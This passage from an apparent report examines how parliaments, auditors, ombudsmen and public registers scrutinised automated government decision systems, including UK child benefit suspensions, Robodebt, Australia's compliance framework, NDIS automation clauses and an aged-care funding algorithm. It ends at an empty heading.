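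Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026) records a minister saying that HMRC realised in mid-October that removing the payroll check had caused problems. The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, and the *Guardian* broke the story later that month. At the end of October HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. On 4 November the chair of the Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, asked a minister in the Commons what data HMRC had used and how he would fix the problem, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025). Ten days later HMRC disclosed in a letter to the committee that the pilot had included a payroll check that the rollout lacked. The committee published the letter. Hillier called HMRC's approach "cavalier", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*.

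In October and November HMRC ran a simpler payroll check on the suspended claims and restored some payments automatically. It also let people confirm their eligibility by phone, gave them four more weeks to reply, apologised, and offered compensation for financial loss or distress. By the end of December it had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). That is more than the number ever found eligible, so a resumed payment did not always mean HMRC had accepted the claim.

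### Whether this was review that worked

The committee obtained an explanation within weeks, then regular figures that let outsiders follow the results month by month. The National Audit Office published a full investigation eight months after the story broke, and Marks accepted all its recommendations. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave families a month to prove their eligibility before stopping any payments, and began with only 50 new cases a week.

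The committee deserves less credit for the first response. HMRC had noticed the problem and stopped opening enquiries before Hillier spoke in the Commons. Claimants' phone calls and press reports came first. The committee's questions may have hastened the changes in November, but it is not possible to separate its influence from that of the press using the records. The committee more clearly succeeded in making HMRC explain itself in writing and keep reporting after press coverage had died down.

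Review also came too late for the 14,400 eligible families, although some of the harm was already visible in the pilot, where about 1,400 of the 3,656 families who lost their payments were not found to be ineligible. HMRC and the board counted the pilot a success because the share of ineligible claimants was higher than in HMRC's other checks. Nobody in Parliament seems to have asked about those 1,400 families.

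The dropped payroll check accounts for only part of the harm, although it became the usual explanation. If the check had removed 12% of cases, as in the pilot, it would have spared about 2,900 families. HMRC restored payments automatically to around 40% of eligible claimants by mid-November, which suggests that a check might have spared up to 5,800. Either way, most of the eligible families would still have lost their money, because HMRC stopped paying before it asked any questions. The month's notice in the new process is therefore probably the more important reform. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed under that process by July ended in a finding of ineligibility, so the data still lead HMRC to flag about as many eligible families as ineligible ones.

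By April 2026 HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC treats the low number of complaints as a good sign, but it could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average to get their payments back. The problem could recur. HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it first estimated, and Marks told the committee that it is considering a longer period for identifying people who have left. An unplanned extension of that period was one of the changes in 2025. This time members know about the proposal in advance and can ask for test results first.

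### What moved each legislature

Journalists mattered in all three cases, but how quickly their reports led to action varied widely. In the Netherlands, action also required an Ombudsman's report, two persistent members of parliament and a reversal by the highest administrative court. In the Horizon case, members and journalists could not get the Post Office to change its position, and only a court that could order disclosure established that the software was faulty. Even then, Parliament did not clear most of the victims until a drama had told their stories to millions of viewers. In the child benefit case, a few days of press coverage were enough to prompt action.

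Official reports were less decisive than their authority might suggest. The Dutch authorities largely carried on after the Ombudsman's correct report in 2017, and the Australian Ombudsman's mistaken report of the same year helped to keep Robodebt going.

The people affected by the child benefit stoppages had advantages over the Dutch parents and the subpostmasters. Thousands lost money within the same few weeks, and their letters mentioned travel, so a parent who had never left the country could see at once that the letter was wrong. Dutch parents did not know what they had supposedly done wrong, and the Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. HMRC also had less to lose by admitting its mistake, since it only had to resume payments it already owed, whereas the Dutch authorities faced billions of euros in compensation and the Post Office faced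 hundreds of unsafe convictions. The Horizon case may also have made British ministers quicker to doubt a computer in 2025. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

The table measures the time from the first prominent public warning to the first formal inquiry, hearing or question on behalf of a committee. Individual members acted earlier in the Netherlands and over Horizon. Warnings inside government also came earlier. Lawyers had questioned Robodebt's averaging in 2014, more than two years before the Senate's inquiry, and the Home Office had explained the limits of its travel data before the 2024 pilot. A prompt inquiry did not guarantee a quick result, since Robodebt's averaging continued for almost three years after the Senate began its inquiry.

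| Case | Type of system | Human role | First warning | First legislative action | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed averaging rule | Staff stopped checking each mismatch; recipients had to disprove the debt | Complaints and press reports, by January 2017 | Senate inquiry, February 2017 | About a month |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Self-learning risk model, with an all-or-nothing recovery rule | Officials reviewed flagged files without knowing the reason for the score | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | Committee of inquiry, July 2020 | Almost three years |
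| Post Office Horizon | Accounting software | Investigators and prosecutors relied on the shortfall it reported | *Computer Weekly*, May 2009 | Commons committee hearing, February 2015 | Almost six years |
| British child benefit | Matching of travel and benefit records | Staff suspended payment first and checked afterwards | Press reports, late October 2025 | Question from the Treasury Committee's chair, 4 November 2025 | About a week |

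## What auditors, ombudsmen and public registers let legislators see

The inquiries into Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and Horizon all began after people had lost money and some subpostmasters had been imprisoned. Auditors and ombudsmen can often inspect systems that a committee can't, and members can at least learn from a public register that a system exists. But a recent Australian case went wrong even though Parliament had examined the law beforehand and added a safeguard.

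### A new word in the law and the old software

Australians on unemployment benefits have to complete set tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has tracked their failures using fixed rules. Someone who reaches five demerit points enters a "penalty zone" if officials judge them capable of doing the tasks. There, the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the benefit, and the person has to reapply and wait four weeks.

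Until April 2022, the law said the head of the employment department "must" impose these penalties if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. It might not be for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day, an example the government gave when it introduced the bill.

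The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that an official still considered whether the person had an excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the software cancelled the benefit immediately, as it had before, and gave nobody an opportunity to consider the second question. The Ombudsman concluded that the 985 cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, which affected 964 people, were unlawful.

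An official had looked at the excuse in every case but had not considered the penalty. A deeming provision treated the cancellations as decisions of the department's head, who had not considered the penalty either.

### How two agencies missed it

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which prepared the change, believed it was aligning the law with existing practice, so it planned no changes to the software. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood the change would not affect Services Australia, and the Ombudsman found no sign of further objections.

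Members of Parliament were badly placed to notice the problem because the bill's explanatory memorandum described the new flexibility but also reflected DEWR's belief that nothing would change in practice.

The agencies' routine checks missed the fault too. DEWR tested the software against the department's own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone had tested it against the Act. Staff who checked individual decisions assumed the automation was lawful. Checking a larger sample would not have helped, because the fault affected every cancellation. But a reviewer who compared a single file with the amended section could have seen that nobody had considered whether to cancel.

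Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. If the cancellations happened at an even rate, about 350 of the 985 came after the lawyers' warning. DEWR did not tell the Ombudsman until late November, nearly five months after the pause. The Ombudsman's office had not discovered the fault itself, but he could then explain it to Parliament and the public.

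### The safeguard that Parliament ordered

Advocacy groups warned about automation when a parliamentary committee examined the 2022 bill. In response, Parliament required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on natural justice, bias, privacy and other matters, but set no deadline. DEWR drafted a framework, then put it aside after the Robodebt report to wait for government-wide rules on automation. A House of Representatives committee asked for the framework in November 2023, as did the Ombudsman in August 2025. In late October 2026, four and a half years after the Act, DEWR was still considering comments on a draft.

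Parliament had reviewed the change in advance and written a safeguard into law, but DEWR could keep cancelling benefits without it. If the Act had suspended automated cancellations until the framework existed, DEWR would have had a strong reason to finish it.

DEWR's first attempt at compensation was also slow and incomplete. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the process unfair because people had to retrieve old records to claim for further losses, even though the agencies had made the mistake. It also found that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who made up 16% of the employment service's users.

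The Ombudsman's figure of 964 covers only one section of the Act. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024 (reported in The Point, 2026). Some of them may have lost nothing, for example because they had found work. But a committee that took 964 as the total could underestimate the problem by a factor of about 300.

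In December 2025 the government promised to fund compensation and human decision-makers, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the head of the department, Duggan, said that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until safeguards were in place, probably in early 2027. But cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026 for people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of a suspension. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected that the department had not answered important questions. It said these rules had led to more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause.

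### Britain's transparency records

Members of the Australian Parliament at least knew that the compliance system existed. In Britain, a House of Lords committee found it "virtually impossible" in 2022 to tell where the justice system used AI, because there was no central register, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*.

The government had published a possible solution, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template about each tool and publish it in an online collection. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes a first tier with a plain summary for the public and a second with more detail for specialists. According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, the records cover a model's training data, the technology behind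 it and how the body manages the risks.

For several years departments largely ignored the standard. In 2024 the government acknowledged that it did not have a full picture of the algorithmic tools its departments were using. Ministers announced in February of that year that departments would have to publish records, but the *Guardian* found in November that none had done so since. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, accepted that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough.

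The number of records then rose from 33 in January 2025 to 125 by April 2026. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the later figure and reports that the government met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by that March.

A department can meet the target without looking very hard, because the target covers only what the department has "identified". The target also left out the many public bodies attached to departments. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", which, read literally, might exclude systems as simple as Robodebt's averaging or the matching of flight records with child benefit claims.

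### What three committees found

In its March 2025 report *Use of AI in Government*, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, drew attention to the 33 records. It warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It also reported that 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated in 2024, which makes their data harder to use and check.

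The follow-up to the committee's report was mixed. The number of records almost quadrupled over about the next fifteen months, but ministers had announced the requirement before the committee reported, so the increase was not entirely the committee's doing. The technology department postponed most of its other deadlines, according to a summary of its letter of 18 May in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). For example, guidance on how departments should report their AI performance in annual reports, which would give every select committee information to question them about, moved from June to December 2026. The government has since abolished the technology department.

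Legislators cannot easily find unregistered systems by tracing spending. The public sector spends more than £26 billion a year on digital technology, but nobody has mapped the spending properly, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published in June. The government replied in October that its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures, according to the committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government also declined to name the public bodies that had not adopted basic data security practices.

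The third committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, went furthest. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September after ten evidence sessions, found that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including official approval before anyone supplies or uses a system that poses a high risk to human rights. Organisations would also have to disclose when they use AI that significantly affects people and explain what it is for.

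The Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee was writing about British law, but the officials who recorded that Australian jobseekers had no excuse are a good example of people who were in the loop without being meaningfully involved.

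### The bill that would have made disclosure a legal duty

British departments publish transparency records because government policy requires it, and a later government could drop the policy without asking Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to change this in September 2024 with the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill. The bill covered systems that inform or recommend administrative decisions as well as those that make them, so it would have applied to the refusal of Dana's claim.

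Public authorities would have had to:

- assess a system's impact before using it
- publish a transparency record
- tell people when a system had played a part in a decision about them, and explain that part
- train the staff who use it
- keep logs that allow someone to reconstruct what the system did.

The bill would also have stopped authorities from buying systems that nobody could scrutinise, and given people an independent way to resolve disputes.

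The Lords debated the bill at second reading in December 2024. The government did not support it, and bills from individual peers rarely become law without government time in the Commons. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2026. The human rights committee revived several of the bill's ideas in its proposals that September, but it can only recommend legislation.

### Lists in America, Canada and the Netherlands

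An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. In December 2023 GAO, Congress's audit body, found that 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but 15 of the 20 lists had missing or inaccurate information.

American agencies have more recently reported 3,611 uses of AI, far more than Britain's 125 records, but their lists include internal uses, such as searching documents, while the British standard mainly covers tools that deal with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. The American lists also have large gaps, because intelligence agencies are exempt and the Defense Department doesn't have to publish its individual uses.

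When an agency's chief AI officer waives the safeguards for a high-impact system, the officer must tell the White House budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. The officer does not have to send the full reasoning to Congress, although a committee could ask for it.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making, in force since 2019, is closer to what a committee needs for a case like Dana's. It covers systems that support an official's decision, and departments must answer a long questionnaire about a system's effects and publish the results before launch. Compliance has been patchy. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden listed 303 automated tools in the federal government, while departments had published only 18 of these assessments. Not all of the 303 tools needed one, so the number of violations can't be calculated from these figures.

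Some of that difference arises because departments can decide what the directive covers. Canada's immigration department published no assessment of Chinook, which displays visa applicants' details in a spreadsheet for officers, because it did not consider that the software automated decisions. In November 2025 the government launched a wider register of more than 400 systems, which makes it easier to ask why a particular tool has no assessment.

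An audit can show how much a register is missing. For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public organisations about their AI systems, and they reported 433. Only 5% were in the national algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Two years earlier, the court had examined nine government algorithms in detail and found that only three met all the auditors' basic requirements. Neither exercise covered every Dutch system, and the nine were not a random sample, but both gave legislators information they could not have got from the register alone.

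A requirement to publish does not guarantee useful information. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### The task force without a list

New York City's council set up one of the first bodies to review a government's algorithms. In 2017 James Vacca, a council member, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of systems they used to make decisions about people, and let the public test the systems with sample data. After objections from officials and companies, the council replaced his proposal with a task force of officials, academics and advocates, which began work in May 2018.

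The law let agencies withhold proprietary information and anything that might interfere with policing. It also gave the task force no power to compel answers. Members asked for a list of the city's systems but never received one. In April 2019 two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, told the council that the task force could not do useful work without details of real systems.

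The final report, published in November 2019, contained general principles but did not assess any system. The members had not even agreed which kinds of software counted as automated decision systems. A list of actual tools would have let them test a definition against examples. It took until 2022 for the council to pass a law requiring agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

### Trade secrets

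Agencies often buy their systems, and suppliers may refuse to reveal how the systems work, as in the *Loomis* and SCHUFA cases. The Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) criticises a lack of scrutiny when British public bodies buy AI.

A legislature can remove much of this barrier, because a government can decide what it will buy. Idaho did so in 2019 for the risk scores that judges use before trial. Its law opens the records used to build and test the scoring tools to public inspection and bars suppliers from withholding them as trade secrets. Canada's directive, which is milder, requires the government to keep the right to access and test the software it buys. Suppliers may charge more or decline to bid on these terms. But committees rarely need the source code, and an auditor can measure error rates without publishing the formula.

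### Legal advice

Ministers used legal privilege to keep the Robodebt advice from the Senate long after income averaging had stopped. A related problem with the Targeted Compliance Framework was that legal advice stayed in draft. DEWR's lawyers did not finish their advice until September 2024, a year after the first warning and two months after the pause in cancellations. Until then, the department could have told a committee that it had no final advice against the cancellations.

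A committee can ask about the law without asking for the legal advice. It can ask which section authorises each step, who last compared the software with that section, and when. In DEWR's case, an honest answer about the cancellations would have exposed the problem. As another remedy, the Ombudsman urged agencies to tell his office quickly about any possible systemic error, before they have settled the legal position.

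### Technical staff

Reviewers also need people who understand the systems. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and GAO created a dedicated science and technology team only in 2019. In Britain, at least 13 regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and several told the human rights committee they needed more money and closer cooperation, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Departments are short of staff too. Beyond the Vote summarises a letter of 11 May 2026 setting out the technology department's plan to raise the share of digital specialists in the civil service from 5% to 10% by 2030.

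Australia's DEWR had programmers who knew the software and lawyers who knew the Act, but nobody checked one against the other. More programmers would not have been enough to fix this. An audit office with a small team might therefore get better results by pairing a lawyer with a programmer on a few systems than by reviewing many systems for technical quality alone.

### Classification

Classified systems are the hardest to review. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who advised the White House on national security law, argues that AI adds a second layer of secrecy. Classification already prevents the public from seeing what security agencies do, so a few insiders, such as the intelligence committees of Congress, inspectors general and agency lawyers, ask officials to explain and justify their actions on the public's behalf. If officials rely on a system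 whose reasoning they can't explain, even people with security clearance may not get a real answer.

Deeks proposes, among other measures, a law modelled on the rules for covert action. Those rules require the president to approve each covert operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. A similar law could require senior approval and notification for the riskiest uses of AI in national security.

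Adversaries could learn to evade a screening tool if they knew how it worked. This is a good reason not to publish the details, but agencies could still share them with a committee that meets in private. A stronger objection to such reporting is that covert operations are relatively few and each has a beginning, whereas AI becomes part of ordinary software gradually. Agencies would have to decide which uses were risky enough to report, and Canada's experience with Chinook suggests that they might define the category narrowly.

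Private notification may also achieve little. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall knew from secret briefings that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but in 2011 they could only hint at it in public. Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked the details. Their experience shows how little informed members can do if they can't explain a problem to colleagues and voters, although the programme did not recommend decisions about individuals. Legislators would learn more under Deeks's proposal, which would work best if they could also publish an unclassified account of what they found.

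Most benefit and tax decisions are not classified, so this problem affects only part of government. It matters most for border checks and watchlists, where someone may face repeated refusals without learning that a system flagged them.

### Whether disclosure has led legislatures to act

The clearest success began in early 2022, when reporters drew attention to the US tax authority's plan to make people verify their identity through a private company's facial recognition before using their online accounts. Senators from both parties objected in writing, and on 7 February the authority announced that it would move away from the technology. The system checked identities and did not recommend tax decisions, but the case shows that legislators can get a system changed within weeks without passing a law.

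Audits have also had an effect. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. In 2021 the city's audit office, which reports to the elected council, warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. The city administration made the decision to stop, so it is unclear how much the council's involvement mattered. In Australia, DEWR had already paused its cancellations when the Ombudsman began his investigation, but his reports put pressure on the government over compensation and the missing framework.

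Examples of a legislature stopping a system because of an entry in a register are much harder to find. That may change, since Britain published most of its records only in 2025 and Canada's wider register is barely a year old. Members may also use registers in ways that leave little trace, such as preparing a question to a minister.

A legislator who read the register entry for Dana's benefit system would probably learn what the system was for, who supplied it and that an official made the final decision. The entry need not include how often the official disagreed with the system or how often the system was wrong. Without those figures, the legislator would have little evidence for asking colleagues to stop the system.

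## Two reviews in the Australian Parliament in 2026

In 2026 the Australian Parliament examined two uses of automated decisions. It reviewed clauses that would let computers make decisions in the national disability scheme before this use began, and it reviewed an aged-care tool after the tool had been setting people's funding for months and had gone wrong. The aged-care tool follows fixed rules, and the disability clauses require fixed rules wherever a decision involves judgement, so neither case shows much about machine learning. But because the same legislature dealt with both in the same year, it is easier to compare early review with late review.

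### What a computer may decide about disability support

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for care, equipment and other support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026. On 14 May the government introduced a bill to slow the growth in the scheme's cost. The government expected the bill to save A$37.8 billion over four years, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing for members, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Automation was a small part of the bill, which also cut funding and tightened eligibility.

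The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the automation clauses let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange in writing for a computer program to act under listed sections of the law. A deeming provision treats the result as the chief executive's own. The program may exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the rules.

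A computer can't literally be satisfied of anything, so the bill has the chief executive make the judgement in advance:

1. The chief executive writes a "standard operating procedure instrument", which lists particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each.
2. The chief executive must be satisfied that a program can establish objectively whether each circumstance exists.
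3. If a case fits one of the circumstances, the program applies the listed outcome.
4. If it fits none of them, the program sends it to a person.

One example in the memorandum is a request for a cheap piece of equipment that appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. A program could approve the request without anyone reviewing it.

Much depends on how well the list anticipates unusual cases. Under the bill, the deadline for claims falls from two years to 90 days on 1 December 2026, but the chief executive can accept a late claim in exceptional circumstances. The memorandum gives the deadline as an example of something a program can check. Suppose a participant claims for physiotherapy 95 days after the session because he has been in hospital. If the instrument requires every claim made after 90 days to be refused, instead of sending those with an explanation to an official,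 nobody will consider his time in hospital. Australian jobseekers lost benefits in a similar way when software kept applying a penalty that officials were supposed to consider first.

The bill listed only four sections for automation, covering the grouping of supports in existing plans, claims, payments and maximum prices. The minister can add more through a legislative instrument, which either house can disallow. If a new section involves judgement, the minister must first be satisfied that automating it is appropriate. The agency is already considering automating checks of the age and residence requirements for joining the scheme. It also expects programs to help officials calculate participants' budgets under a planning method that starts in April 2027. A budget matters far more than whether one invoice arrived on time, but members voted on the bill before the agency had worked out how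 far to automate budgets.

A note in the bill confirms that the usual Australian exemption applies, so a program that only recommends an outcome generally needs no authority in the Act. The agency could bring recommendations under the new clauses, because those clauses also cover part of a decision. If it did not, a program could propose Omar's budget to an official, and the agency would not have to publish a procedure or tell Omar about the program.

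### The government's case and its critics

The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, many of them already by computer, and the government argued that staff could not process that many by hand. Even one minute of human attention per claim would take 11,000 hours a day, the work of nearly 1,500 full-time staff. The government also argued that the clauses would remove any doubt that an existing practice was lawful, apply rules consistently and keep a senior person answerable, since the chief executive can't delegate the automation powers.

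The chief executive must take "all reasonable steps", which might include legal checks and testing, to ensure that a program does only what the law allows. But failing to take those steps doesn't make the program's decisions invalid, and neither does failing to tell someone that a program made the decision. The government's reason was that doubts about validity could disrupt payments to large numbers of people. That is a fair concern, because participants could lose support during a legal dispute. Courts can still review the decisions and find them invalid on other grounds. Even so, the agency has less reason to test a program than it would if skipping the test could invalidate its decisions.

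The clauses on correcting mistakes also have limits. The chief executive "may" replace a result that is not "correct or preferable", and can backdate the new one. A participant can request a replacement by complaining but has no right to one. The bill keeps merits review where the Act already provides it but doesn't extend it. Read literally, the ban on delegation also means the chief executive must make each replacement personally. If one claim in a thousand went wrong, that would be 660 corrections a day, so most would probably have to happen some other way.

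Critics wanted more than this. Georgia van Toorn, an NDIS expert quoted by the Parliamentary Library, argued that if algorithms determine who gets support, their rules, modelling and training data must be open to scrutiny. In its *Supplementary Submission to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee Inquiry* (2026), the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations listed amendments that it called "the minimum required as a starting point". The independent senator David Pocock still considered the automation clauses unacceptable when the final amendments came, according to abilityNEWS's *The end of the NDIS*.

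### The questions that committees ask

Australian committees have asked much the same questions about earlier automation clauses. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that a parliamentary committee asked about merits review, the correction of errors, oversight and routine audits. The committee also asked whether anyone would compare a program's results with what the minister would have decided independently. The minister gave detailed answers on biosecurity, where a program determines whether an arriving ship must file extra paperwork about pests or health.

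The table puts those questions, and the usual one about judgement, to the NDIS bill.

| Question | Answer for the NDIS |
|---|---|
| Does the program make judgements? | Yes, in circumstances that the chief executive has listed |
| Can anyone correct an error? | The chief executive may substitute a new result |
| Is there merits review? | Only where the Act already provides it |
| Who oversees the program? | The chief executive, who must take "all reasonable steps" |
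| Will anyone audit it routinely? | The agency plans audits, which the memorandum treats as one possible step |
| Will anyone compare its results with a person's? | The annual report must give the kinds of result found to be wrong |

The last answer is the least satisfactory, because an annual report could mention "late claims wrongly refused" without revealing whether there were five or 50,000. The chief executive may publish more but doesn't have to, and errors that nobody looked for wouldn't appear. A committee that wanted an error rate or an override rate would still have to ask for it.

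### What fourteen weeks of scrutiny changed

The Senate sent the bill to its Community Affairs Legislation Committee on the day the government introduced it, with a report due on 16 June. The Greens proposed 6 August, but the Senate refused. According to ANPA's *Senate Submission Guide* (2026), which advocates wrote to help families take part, submissions closed on 29 May. That left people 15 days to respond to a long and technical bill. The joint statement *NDIS reforms risk real harm without proper consultation* called the timetable "unreasonable and inadequate". The Senate later extended the inquiry to 14 August, eight days later than the Greens had proposed.

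The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July. Only one of the changes listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) concerned automation. It requires the chief executive to put a proposed operating procedure on the agency's website seven days before making it. The government made this change in response to concerns raised during the Senate inquiry, so the committee had some influence before it reported.

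A week's notice lets advocates read a procedure and object to it publicly, and someone might spot the problem with Omar's claim. But the memorandum describes no duty to invite or answer comments. The finished procedure is a "notifiable" instrument, so the agency must register it but neither house can disallow it. Parliament can therefore reject the minister's decision to automate a new section, but not the rules the program follows.

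The Australian Psychological Society complained in *NDIS Bill passing the Senate* that the committee's majority made a single recommendation, to pass the bill. The governing Labor Party then reached a deal with the Coalition, the main opposition. Hours before the final vote on 18 August, the government produced dozens of further amendments, according to InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026).

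The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists changes on kickbacks, whistleblowers, round-the-clock care and other matters, but none on automation. One change that would have helped Robodebt's victims requires the agency, before recovering a debt, to tell the participant that it exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and then explain its decision. According to press reports gathered by abilityNEWS, the two houses made 63 changes in total but kept the power to automate decisions. The government's own lists show only one change to that power in either house, the seven days' notice.

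InDaily Queensland reports that the Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 12, with 40 of the 76 senators voting. Australian parties "pair" absent senators with opponents who also stay out of the vote, so that absences don't affect the result. The bill passed comfortably, but the count understates its support because the two parties behind the deal hold far more than 28 seats. The bill received assent on 20 August, fourteen weeks after its introduction, and the automation clauses were due to take effect a week later.

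The bill also requires an independent review of the changes and a report to Parliament. The government's memorandum ties the review's timing to another review that must begin in October 2027, but the government's July summary gives 2029. The required topics include access, appeal rights and the quality of support, but not automation.

### An algorithm with the last word on home care

Older Australians who want subsidised help through the Support at Home programme first have an assessment, and the assessor records their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then applies rules in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 to place each person in one of eight funding levels, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. A second algorithm sets the person's priority for the programme.

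HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had buttons for doing so. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an email from 14 October 2025, marked as highly important, in which officials were exchanging "dot points on override". When a new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November, assessors could no longer change the result. In *Senate Speech*, the Coalition senator Scarr told colleagues that the official user guide ruled out such changes.

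Scarr also quoted Lynda Henderson, who had helped to develop the tool. Henderson had no complaint about the questions but called the scoring algorithm "absolutely ridiculously simplistic". She said "the worst thing the government did" was to stop assessors from overriding it.

The assessors had interviewed the older person and could see that a result looked wrong, but they had no authority to change it. This was the reverse of Dana's case, where the official had the authority to change her outcome but saw too little of her situation. Because the assessors could not override results, their override rate would have been zero however many results were wrong.

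The department insisted, correctly, that the tool was not AI, but that made no difference to anyone who received the wrong level of care.

### How the problem reached the Senate

People could ask for a review of their assessment. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Result affirmed | 92 |
| Result varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
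| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the results that they affirmed or altered, but 24% of all the results in the table. A critic could quote the first figure and a minister the second, but appeal figures like these don't measure the tool's error rate. People who withdrew may have given up, or the department may have solved their problem another way.

The figures also don't separate mistakes in the answers from faults in the scoring. This matters because the department held assessors responsible for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Training might help if assessors were entering answers badly, but not if the scoring gave too little weight to a serious need. Monique Ryan, an independent member of the House, replied that the department had "missed the point". Assessors could not correct a wrong result,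 whatever its cause.

Senators obtained more useful information at an estimates hearing, where they learned that the department had not trialled the algorithm before introducing it or consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override, Aged Care Guide reported. The department later cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to revise the algorithm. The two accounts are compatible, because a trial can show that people understand the questions without showing that the final scoring gives them the right level of care.

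Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight. Anne Ruston, the Coalition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override, which the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored. According to Aged Care Insite, it would have let a qualified assessor overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority. As described there, an override could only raise a result. That would have protected people from losing support on an assessor's opinion, but every override would have added to costs, and the department stressed that money for aged care was limited.

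The Senate had passed the bill by 2 July despite Labor's opposition, Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. The government offered an override for "outlier" cases on the morning of the vote, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, then promised a new way to handle disputed results. The following month the Senate agreed to a Greens motion against the tool without a recorded vote. The party gives its account in *Labor humiliation*.

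Neither vote restored the override, because a bill must also pass the House, where Labor has a majority, and a Senate motion doesn't change the law. But the votes coincided with the government's first concessions, and the offer on the morning of the vote is hard to explain without them.

### What the Ombudsman found

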